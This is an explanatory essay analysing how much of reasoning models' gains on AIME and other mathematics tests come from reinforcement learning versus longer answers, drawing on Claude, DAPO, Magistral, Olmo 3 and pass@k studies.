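Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores of 23.3% with thinking off and 61.3% with thinking on both come from the finished model, after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to think at length, and that a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the user's message, sets the maximum number of thinking tokens. Switching thinking off changes that prompt but not the model's weights, so the two scores do not compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

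The model's true score before reinforcement learning could be higher or lower than 23.3%. Reinforcement learning may have improved its short answers as well as its long ones, in which case the earlier score would be lower. Anthropic may also have trained the model to be brief with thinking off, which would hold down the 23.3%; the system card describes this mode as more concise. Anthropic ran safety tests on an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning, but its announcement gives no AIME score for that snapshot.

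With thinking off, the model can still reason through a problem in its visible answer, and it writes more there than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The 38-point gap between the two modes therefore measures how much extra length helps a model already trained to use it. Estimating the effect of the training requires a comparison with an earlier model, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the closest one available.

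### Epoch AI's even split

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH and the OTIS Mock AIME. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning thinking on multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

One analysis measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to raise the score as much. Its central estimate for the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was about 10, within a range of 1 to 100. It credited training with the gain from the old model to the new one with thinking off, and thinking time with the rest. The two parts were roughly equal. Because these gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives a factor of about 3.2 for each part.

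Epoch AI acknowledges that this division is rough because the new model's answers were longer even with thinking off. Some of the gain it credits to training could come from longer answers.

### Ord's comparison at equal length

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. He plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of output tokens and drew a line through the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its different settings. The line estimates what the new model would score if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord attributes the gap between the old model's score and the line above it to training, and the rise along the line to longer answers.

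| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |

The longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the old model's. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* describes a trend on the mock AIME in which the score would rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times as many tokens, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, answers 30 times as long would add about 44 points, which agrees with the table.

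The 4-point figure is uncertain because Ord had to extend the line beyond the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortest answers were already two to three times as long as the old model's. The trend also cannot stay straight for long near a score of zero. Ord notes that an S-shaped curve would fit better there and would mean training contributed more, but that longer answers would still contribute substantially more than training on any such curve.

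### Why the two splits differ

Ord compares scores in percentage points, while Epoch AI converts them into compute. Ord also removes the effect of the longer answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives with thinking off, while Epoch AI counts that effect as part of the improvement due to training.

An example with invented scores separates the two choices. Suppose the old model scores 5%, and the new one scores 20% with thinking off and 54% with it on. Suppose also that the new model would score 9% at the old model's length. As in Ord's mock AIME result, the total gain is 49 points, and 4 of them remain at equal length. The share due to training is then:

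| Unit | Training gets the whole gain with thinking off (5% to 20%) | Training gets only the gain at equal length (5% to 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 31% | 8% |
| Equivalent compute | 50% | 20% |

The lower row assumes that score follows a standard S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. Going from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.75, and going from 20% to 54% multiplies them by 4.7. The two steps therefore need almost the same multiple of compute, although the second is more than twice as large in percentage points. As a result, training can be credited with half of the improvement or a twelfth of it, based on the same scores.

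Ord's correction is the better method for the narrower question of whether training improved answers of a given length, because Epoch AI's split also includes the effect of answers doubling or tripling in length. It is less clear which unit to use. People quote points, but points make progress near the bottom of the scale look small.

Neither method can fully separate training from length, because the effect of each depends on the other. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long chains of thought productively. The 92% is the share of the gain that would disappear if the trained model had to write as briefly as the old one. It is not an estimate of how much the old model would have gained by writing 30 times as much.

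Ord is mainly concerned about cost. Reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, and developers pay that once, but they pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to part of this argument, counting a gain as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises relative to the cost of a person doing the same task.

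Even a long answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to an AIME question cost less than paying a person for the time the exam allows. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens, including thinking tokens, so an answer of 64,000 tokens cost $0.96. The exam gives students an average of 12 minutes per question, which would cost $4 at $20 an hour. A thirtyfold increase in cost per answer would still matter to a developer that serves millions of such answers a day.

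### Whether 3.7 was built from 3.5

Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI bases this on Anthropic's description of the standard mode as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". That phrase could just as easily describe the model's performance as how Anthropic built it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had new pretraining. According to its system card, Anthropic trained it on public internet data through November 2024, the month after releasing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it must have learned from some text that the older model had never seen. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it added that text in a short extra round of training or pretrained a new base model.

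If the base did improve, part of the gain that Epoch AI and Ord credit to reasoning training came from pretraining. Ord points out that this would strengthen the case that reinforcement learning did little when answers are the same length. The 38-point gap between the two modes doesn't depend on the assumption that the base stayed the same, although a better base may have made long thinking more productive.

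### Whether more tokens alone would have been enough

The evidence lacks a comparison between a reasoning model and a model without reasoning training that generates as many tokens. A chat model usually stops after a short solution, so researchers have instead used the extra tokens to generate many answers and take a majority vote.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares GPT-4o with R1 on DeepSeek-AI's set of 366 contest problems from 2024. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of them with an average of 711 tokens per answer, while R1 solved 61.8% with 8,793 thinking tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though those answers total about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

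Claude allows a closer comparison than GPT-4o and R1, which have different base models. DeepSeek-AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 26.7% with a vote over 64 answers. The vote uses 64 times as many tokens as one answer, and Epoch AI measured roughly 20 to 60 times as many for a single answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. For a similar number of tokens, voting added 10.7 points, while the newer model's thinking added 45.3. Epoch AI measured length on other tests, so the token match is approximate, but the difference in gains is too large for that to matter much.

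Voting helps so little because every attempt starts again from the question. A later attempt cannot use an earlier one's intermediate results or correct its mistakes.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single attempt then succeeds 1.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 17%. Now suppose the model checks every step and retries each wrong one once. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time and the whole solution 44% of the time, with far fewer tokens than 16 full attempts. This example assumes that the model detects every mistake, a skill it has to learn.

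Balachandran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could use feedback in this way. In one experiment on AIME 2025, they collected up to 256 separate answers per question, and pass@k rose steadily with the logarithm of k. In another, they gave the model up to 32 attempts in sequence. After each wrong attempt, a second copy of GPT-4o, which had seen the correct answer, criticised the solution without revealing it.

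On the AIME, GPT-4o gained less from these sequential attempts than from separate ones. Balachandran and colleagues suggest it was poor at finding flaws in its own mathematics. o1 showed the opposite pattern and benefited more from the feedback. This supports the view that training supplied the ability to build on earlier work, and that longer answers help much less without that ability. Researchers have since found better ways to sample from base models without this training, which weakens the case somewhat.

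Answer length also predicts accuracy poorly among trained models. In the same study, R1 scored 56.0% on AIME 2025, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but used at least five times as many tokens.

### The same switch in Claude 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which have the same switch. Its launch announcement gives their scores on AIME 2025, with up to 64,000 thinking tokens:

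| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.1 | 70.5 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.9 | 75.5 | 41.6 |

The differences are close to the 38 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the previous year's exam. Opus 4, the larger and more expensive model, had almost no advantage over Sonnet 4 in short answers. With thinking on, it led by 5 points, which is one or two questions on a 30-question exam.

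Claude's answers without thinking seem to have improved between generations. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.0% on the harder mathematics test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.0%. Without token counts, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from better training and how much from longer visible answers.

Thinking adds far fewer points on tests where the model already does well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that thinking raised Opus 4's score on an official version of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, from 90.9% to 98.7%. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the score rose from 95.4% to 97.9%, and nearly all of that improvement came from logical reasoning rather than reading comprehension.

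Some newer Claude models run only in extended thinking mode, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Extended thinking*. Outsiders cannot repeat the on/off comparison with them.

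## Reproductions on other base models, and the dispute over what the training adds

Other groups soon tried reinforcement learning on models that DeepSeek had not built. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. *Magistral* (2025), from the French AI company Mistral, started from the company's own chat model, Mistral Medium 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used a 7-billion-weight base model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released all of its training data.

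| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | near 0 | 50 |
| Magistral Medium | Mistral Medium 3 (chat) | 26.8 | 73.6 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Olmo 3 7B (base) | close to DAPO's | close to DAPO's |

All three gains are about 50 points, so the jump does not depend on DeepSeek's base model. Some researchers think the training gives models new ability, and others think it makes them reliably solve problems they could already solve occasionally.

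### DAPO: the same base, 30% or 50%

DeepSeek had run its own experiment on Qwen2.5-32B and reported 47% on AIME 2024. When the DAPO team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied standard GRPO to the same model, it reached only 30%. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper, and added five changes one after another:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
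|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| Give every token the same weight in the update | 42 |
| Keep only groups with both correct and wrong answers | 50 |

The clip limit affects how much the model explores. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012 before the token stops contributing to the update, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. The model therefore settles quickly on what it already tends to write, and its answers to a question become nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 28% let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further.

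The size of each step in the table depends on the order in which the changes were added, but the total does not. Twenty of the 50 points came from the details of the method, so a disappointing run is weak evidence that a base model lacks the ability.

The training set had 17,000 mathematics problems. The team used a language model to rewrite those with non-integer answers to have integer answers, as on the AIME. For example, one problem's answer was 11 − 2√6. The rewritten version gave the form of that answer as k − m√n and made k + m + n the new answer.

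The DAPO team reports using about half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run on the same model, which took over 10,000, so DAPO's run took about 5,000. At 512 answers per step, that is about 2.6 million answers. If every answer had reached the limit of 20,480 tokens, the run would have used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute for pretraining Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens. Most answers were shorter, although generating the groups that the team discarded took some additional compute. The share is therefore about as small as for R1-Zero.

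DAPO's starting score of nearly zero exaggerates its gain. The base model probably failed many questions because it did not answer in the expected format. Ettinger and colleagues list 15.7% on AIME 2024 for the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained in long reasoning. DAPO's gain over the chat version is 34 points.

### Magistral: the score of the actual starting point

In DeepSeek's comparison of V3 with R1, the "before" score belongs to a sibling model. Mistral's comparison avoids this problem because the reinforcement learning started from Mistral Medium 3 itself, with no fine-tuning on reasoning examples in between. *Magistral* gives these scores, averaged over 64 runs:

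| | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 26.8 | 73.6 | 46.8 |
| AIME 2024, vote over 64 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 46.6 |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 21.2 | 64.9 | 43.7 |
| AIME 2025, vote over 64 | 30.0 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

A single answer from the trained model beats a majority vote over 64 answers from the starting model by 30 points on the 2024 exam and 35 on the 2025 exam. A majority vote can only return the starting model's most common answer, so the training did more than make the model give that answer more consistently.

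Mistral began with about 700,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. To filter out problems that were too easy or too hard, it had an older model, Mistral Large 2, attempt each one 16 times, and removed those the model always missed or usually solved. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-weight model on the remainder and used it to grade the whole collection again. In this second pass, Mistral kept hard problems that would have seemed unsolvable based on the older model's attempts. It also removed problems on which most of the new model's answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, since the key was then probably wrong.

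As training went on, Mistral made the problems harder and raised the answer length allowed without penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. In an analysis of a smaller model's run, the reward rose with the logarithm of answer length, and Mistral concludes that the improvement came mainly from longer answers. This agrees with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Mistral also trained a 24-billion-weight model on one subject at a time. Training on mathematics alone raised its AIME 2024 score from 32.2% to 62.5%. Training on programming alone, with no mathematics problems, raised it from 32.2% to 49.7%. That 17.5-point gain probably came from general habits, such as working at length and checking results, that let the model use mathematics it already knew, since programming problems could not have taught it new theorems.

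DeepSeek had reported that small models do better when trained on a larger reasoning model's outputs than when trained with reinforcement learning. Mistral found no such difference. Its 24-billion-weight model scored 65.8% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone and 65.4% after fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's solutions. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave 70.7%.

### Olmo 3: a base whose training data is public

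Anyone can search Olmo 3's training text to check whether the base model had seen the test or had learned from other reasoning models. For the RL-Zero run in mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues collected 13,300 problems, removed any that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests, and dropped those the base model solved in all eight attempts. The AIME score rose steeply over the first couple of hundred steps, then slowly. They describe the initial and final scores as close to DAPO's, though their model was less than a quarter of the size and trained for about a tenth as many steps.

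RL-Zero skips fine-tuning on reasoning examples after pretraining, but its base model had already been trained on many such examples. The main pretraining run of nearly 6 trillion tokens was followed by "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material. This material included reasoning traces from other companies' models, among them Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini, and exercises written with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini that demonstrate skills such as noticing an error and backtracking.

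The reasoning data used in midtraining seems to matter a great deal. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on two early versions of the base model that differed in their midtraining data. The version with too little reasoning data did not learn to check its answers or backtrack, and its answers stopped getting longer. If other developers' base models differ in the same way, identical reinforcement learning will raise their scores by very different amounts.

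The team also built a finished reasoning model from the larger Olmo 3 base, which has 32 billion weights. Its scores after each stage were:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 73.5 | 66.2 |
| Preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 76.0 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 76.8 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 80.6 | 78.1 |

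As with R1, imitation had already produced most of the score before the last round of reinforcement learning. The final 1,550 steps ran on 224 GPUs for 21 days, or 113,000 GPU-hours. That is about 11% of the roughly 1.04 million GPU-hours used for pretraining, including midtraining and the extension to longer texts. With slightly less GPU time, DeepSeek gained 62 points on AIME 2024 with R1-Zero, compared with 3.8 here. The compute needed to gain a point therefore depends heavily on where the model starts. The team stopped because it ran out of compute, and noted that scores were still rising.

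### Why results on Qwen models need care

Many academic experiments on reinforcement learning use Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which are free to download and unusually good at mathematics for their size. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that part of this strength on older tests comes from contamination. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the question word for word more than half the time, and often gave the right answer without being shown the full question. It could not complete any of the questions from a test published after its release. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could rarely complete even the MATH-500 questions.

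To get a clean measurement, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. Only correct rewards reliably improved the Qwen model on these problems. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce real improvement in Qwen models, but a higher score on MATH-500 is poor evidence that it has.

Wu and colleagues consider Qwen2.5 results unreliable on tests including the AIME. The 2024 exam took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so DAPO's 50% could include some remembered questions. But contamination is unlikely to explain the jump in general. Magistral Medium does not use a Qwen base and gained almost as much on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one. It also scored between 63.7% and 69.3% on translations of the 2024 exam into six languages, compared with 73.6% in English, so it was not relying on the exact English wording.

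### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when trained with rewards that did not favor correct answers. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. These random and incorrect rewards mostly failed to help Llama models and Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

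A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues note that the Qwen mathematics models often reason by writing Python code and predicting its output without running it. These answers were more accurate than the models' others, and their share rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with useless rewards. They propose that clipping causes this, because it holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Random rewards raise and lower the probability of every kind of answer equally often, but clipping shifts the model towards the answers it already prefers, which in Qwen's case happened to be the more accurate ones.

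Two later experiments found no gain from random rewards. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base with them, and its scores stayed flat or fell on every test. They take this as evidence that their base had not memorised test questions for the training to bring out. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 113,000 problems with step-by-step solutions, then rewarded its answers by coin flip. Its average over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 stayed at 29.67%, while correct rewards raised it to 38%.

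Fine-tuning probably explains why the same model no longer responded to coin-flip rewards, because it had already produced the easy gains. It had brought the MATH-500 score to 79.0%, while Shao and colleagues' random rewards raised the untuned model's score from about 50% to only about 71%. The AIME scores fit this explanation. The fine-tuned model solved one of the 30 questions on the 2024 exam, and training with correct rewards raised that to eight.

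Random rewards are therefore a useful control for these experiments. If a model improves as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the training has changed its style rather than its mathematical ability. Nobody has published such a control for o1, and running one on V3-Base would be expensive. But no one has shown that random rewards can produce a jump like R1-Zero's on the AIME.

### Seeds and prompts

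Small experiments are also vulnerable to chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many published reasoning models under the same conditions. Changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens a model samples, moved single-run scores by several points on small tests such as AIME 2024. Changes in hardware, software and prompt format also shifted scores. In these retests, many of the gains reported for reinforcement learning on small models shrank to a few points or disappeared, while gains from fine-tuning on reasoning examples held up better.

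Averaging many runs removes most of the seed effect. Ettinger and colleagues repeated each of their tests three times on 14 models. For AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per question, the standard deviation between repeats was 0.54 points. The particular 30 questions chosen for the exam add far more uncertainty than that.

The choice of prompt matters most when measuring a model's score before reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues found that their base model did much better with a plain prompt than with the tagged format used for finished reasoning models, because it had seen almost no such formatting. If a researcher tests a base model with an unfamiliar template, its score will be low, and the measured gain from reinforcement learning will include the effect of learning the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) found this kind of error in several papers whose baselines were lower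 than the scores other groups had measured for the same models.

These effects can create or erase a gain of five or ten points. They are far too small to explain Magistral's 47-point gain, which was averaged over 64 runs and measured from a chat model that already followed instructions.

### How pass@k could reveal what a model already knew

Suppose a base model solves a question once in 50 attempts and the trained model solves it nine times in ten. Training raises the single-attempt score from 2% to 90%, but the base model could already solve the question. Researchers therefore test whether training adds ability by giving both models many attempts and comparing pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts.

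If c of a model's n attempts at a question are correct, the standard estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, there are 1,820 possible selections, and 1,001 contain only wrong answers. The estimate for that question is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. The exam score is the average of its questions' estimates.

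The model with the higher pass@1 does not always have the higher pass@k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten questions in 10% of its attempts. After training, it might solve six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solve the other four.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

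The trained model scores five times as high with one attempt, but the base model scores higher when both get nine or more. Training can have this effect because it shifts probability towards methods that earned rewards on many problems. The model may then stop using a rarer method that would have solved the last four questions.

### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such crossings in practice. It compares Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, drawing up to hundreds of answers to each question on mathematics, programming or images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew.

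They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. The trained model was selecting from methods the base model already used. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, instead improved on the base model at every k, because those solutions introduced new methods.

Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, take the same view, writing that under practical budgets much of the gain is a sharpening of existing ability. Their results for two small Qwen3 base models, averaged over three training runs, allow a limited test. They used GRPO and eight attempts per question:

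| Base model and test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@8 before | pass@8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 4.7 | 12.4 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 51.8 | 80.4 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

The gain in the last row is almost entirely sharpening. Before training, the 4-billion-weight model already solved nine in ten MATH-500 questions within eight attempts, and training let it solve eight in ten with one. Its pass@8 on the AIME also rose, but by a smaller proportion than its pass@1. When Chen and Pang added guidance from a larger model to the same training, its pass@8 on AIME 2024 rose to 33.3%. That fits Yue and colleagues' finding that outside help extends a model's range more than its own rewards do.

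Mistral's small model may show a similar narrowing. When Mistral applied reinforcement learning to the version it had already fine-tuned on Magistral Medium's solutions, the single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 65.4% to 70.7%, while the score for a vote over 64 answers fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. This is weak evidence at most, because the fall amounts to only two questions and the vote score on AIME 2025 stayed at 76.7%.

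Recent base models provide stronger support. The three base models in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* already reach 90% or more on AIME 2026 with 32 attempts per problem, which leaves few problems that they could solve only after reinforcement learning. Some of this performance may come from reasoning traces in their pretraining data, as it does for Olmo 3.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

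Pass@k at large k is a doubtful measure of ability on the AIME, because there are only 1,000 possible answers and a model given many attempts can hit the right one by luck. A program that guessed at random would be right at least once on 3% of questions with 32 attempts, 23% with 256 and 64% with 1,024. Language models guess better than that, since they can often narrow the options to answers that are small, even or a multiple of 3. A base model whose answers vary widely benefits more from lucky guesses than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer.

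Wen, Liu and colleagues made this objection in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer and the reasoning were both correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. The base model caught up on plain pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with as many as 1,024 attempts.

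In the ten-question example, suppose all of the base model's correct answers to the last four questions were lucky. Under the stricter measure, its score could never exceed 60%, and the curves would no longer cross.

The stricter measure relies on a language model as judge, and Petrov and colleagues found that such judges can score proofs far too highly. This could reverse Wen and colleagues' conclusion only if the judge's errors favoured the trained model, which is possible because trained models write out more of their steps and base models skip many. Guessing also can't explain everything Yue and colleagues saw. They read some of the base models' solutions to hard questions and found valid reasoning. Their crossings also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

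In November 2026, *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) still described the matter as debated and cited these two papers as the opposing positions.

### Longer training

Another reply is that training was too short in the experiments where base models caught up. Nvidia researchers tested this in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and periodically reset the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. The starting model failed every attempt at some tasks, mainly logic puzzles unlike anything in its earlier training, whereas the trained model solved them almost every time. Sharpening cannot explain those cases, unless the starting model would have succeeded with more attempts than the researchers gave it.

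The range of problems the model could solve grew least where the starting model was already strong. On some mathematics tests, pass@k at large k stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The starting model had also been trained on R1's solutions, so it was not an ordinary base model. *ProRL* is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but it only weakly supports the claim that the AIME jumps came from such an extension.

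The DAPO team also believes that its training added something new. It reports that checking and reflection were virtually absent from its model's early answers and common later. Ettinger and colleagues believe the same of their training of Olmo 3, whose pass@32 on the AIME rose along with pass@1. They interpret this as the model moving beyond its initial capabilities.

Neither observation settles the question. A behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers looks absent to someone reading a few dozen, but it will still occur in a training run that generates millions. A rise in pass@32 can also come from sharpening. If a model's chance of solving a question rises from 1% to 10% per attempt, its pass@32 on that question rises from 28% to 97%, although the model could solve it from the start. Only much larger values of k would show whether the base model eventually catches up, but at those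 values lucky guesses can distort AIME results.

### Better sampling from the base model

If the solutions are already in the base model, it should be possible to get them out without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by sampling answers in proportion to their probability under the base model raised to a power, such as 4. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

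Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, which can give different results from sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose a model starts an answer with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. A has six equally likely continuations, so each complete answer starting with A has a probability of 10%. B has only one continuation, so its complete answer has a probability of 40%. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power favours A by 84% to 16%, but doing the same with complete answers favours B by 98% to 2%. Sharpening complete answers takes account of what follows the first token, so it avoids likely openings that leave the model unsure how to continue.

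No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes part of a solution, rewrites it from a random point, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how the likelihoods of the two compare. The method needs no answer key and no change to the weights. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling from the base model | 49.6 |
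| Low temperature | 69.0 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 |
| Training with GRPO | 78.5 |

Better sampling alone recovered 87% of the gain from training. Just lowering the temperature recovered two thirds, so scoring the base model at a high temperature can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is.

The result cannot be applied directly to the AIME jumps. It uses one of the models that Wu and colleagues suspect memorised MATH-500, and a method that favours likely text will find memorised solutions. Karan and Du's method also generates several times as many tokens as a normal answer. Most importantly, the GRPO model in this comparison writes fairly short solutions. R1-Zero's answers ran to thousands of tokens, and nobody has yet got such answers from V3-Base by sampling alone. The vote over 64 answers from Mistral Medium 3 also scored 30 points below the trained model,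 although voting is a much cruder method.

### Whether pretraining had already paid for the ability

If Yue and colleagues are right, most of the ability behind a 50-point jump came from pretraining, and a base model's pass@1 greatly understates it. Reinforcement learning then turns a success rate of a few percent into a reliable one, which would explain how it can raise scores so much with less than 1% of the compute. The method would also have a limit, because once a model solves nearly every problem its base model can sometimes solve, further gains have to come from a better base model or a stronger teacher.

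Wen and colleagues argue that the base model often reached its correct answers by luck, so pass@k overstates how much of the ability to reason correctly came from pretraining. If they are right, reinforcement learning added a good part of that ability. *ProRL* goes further and implies that developers could keep adding new abilities with more reinforcement learning, at least on tasks that the base model has hardly seen.

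The evidence suggests that sharpening accounts for most of the AIME gain. Training on programming alone raised the score of Mistral's model by 17.5 points, base models solve many AIME questions within a few dozen attempts, and R1-Zero could learn only because its base model already succeeded sometimes. The gain is still useful in practice. A base model that solves a question in 10% of its attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of including a correct answer, and the user still has to identify that answer. Training does this search once, so that users don't have to repeat it for every question.

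"Pretraining" is also too broad a term for where the ability came from. In the smaller Olmo 3 base model, midtraining on 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total, raised the average score on a set of mathematics tests from 23.5% to 59.8%. Much of the ability that reinforcement learning later brought out may have entered the model in that short stage, through solutions and reasoning traces written by other language models.

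## From o1 to o3 and Grok 4: what more reinforcement learning bought

R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME using less than 1% of its base model's training compute. Developers could therefore multiply RL compute many times before it matched pretraining compute. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI reported another tenfold increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. On OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase added about 16 points on the AIME. The first such increases added almost nothing to total training compute, but later ones multiply it.

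### The slopes of OpenAI's charts

The two charts in OpenAI's launch post for o1, one for training compute and one for inference compute, have logarithmic horizontal axes without numbers. A later version added relative numbers, and Ord uses it in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* to confirm that each chart covers a hundredfold range. At the o3 launch in April 2025, OpenAI showed a third chart, which follows o1 over three orders of magnitude of training compute and o3 over one more. Ord's readings are approximate:

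| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, training | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1 and o3, training | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The slope for training is about half the slope for inference, so RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Ten times more RL compute gives about the same gain as three times more inference compute, and 10,000 times more RL compute gives about the same gain as 100 times more inference compute.

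Training also has half the slope when accuracy is measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4, while going from 20% to 80% multiplies them by 16, or 4 squared.

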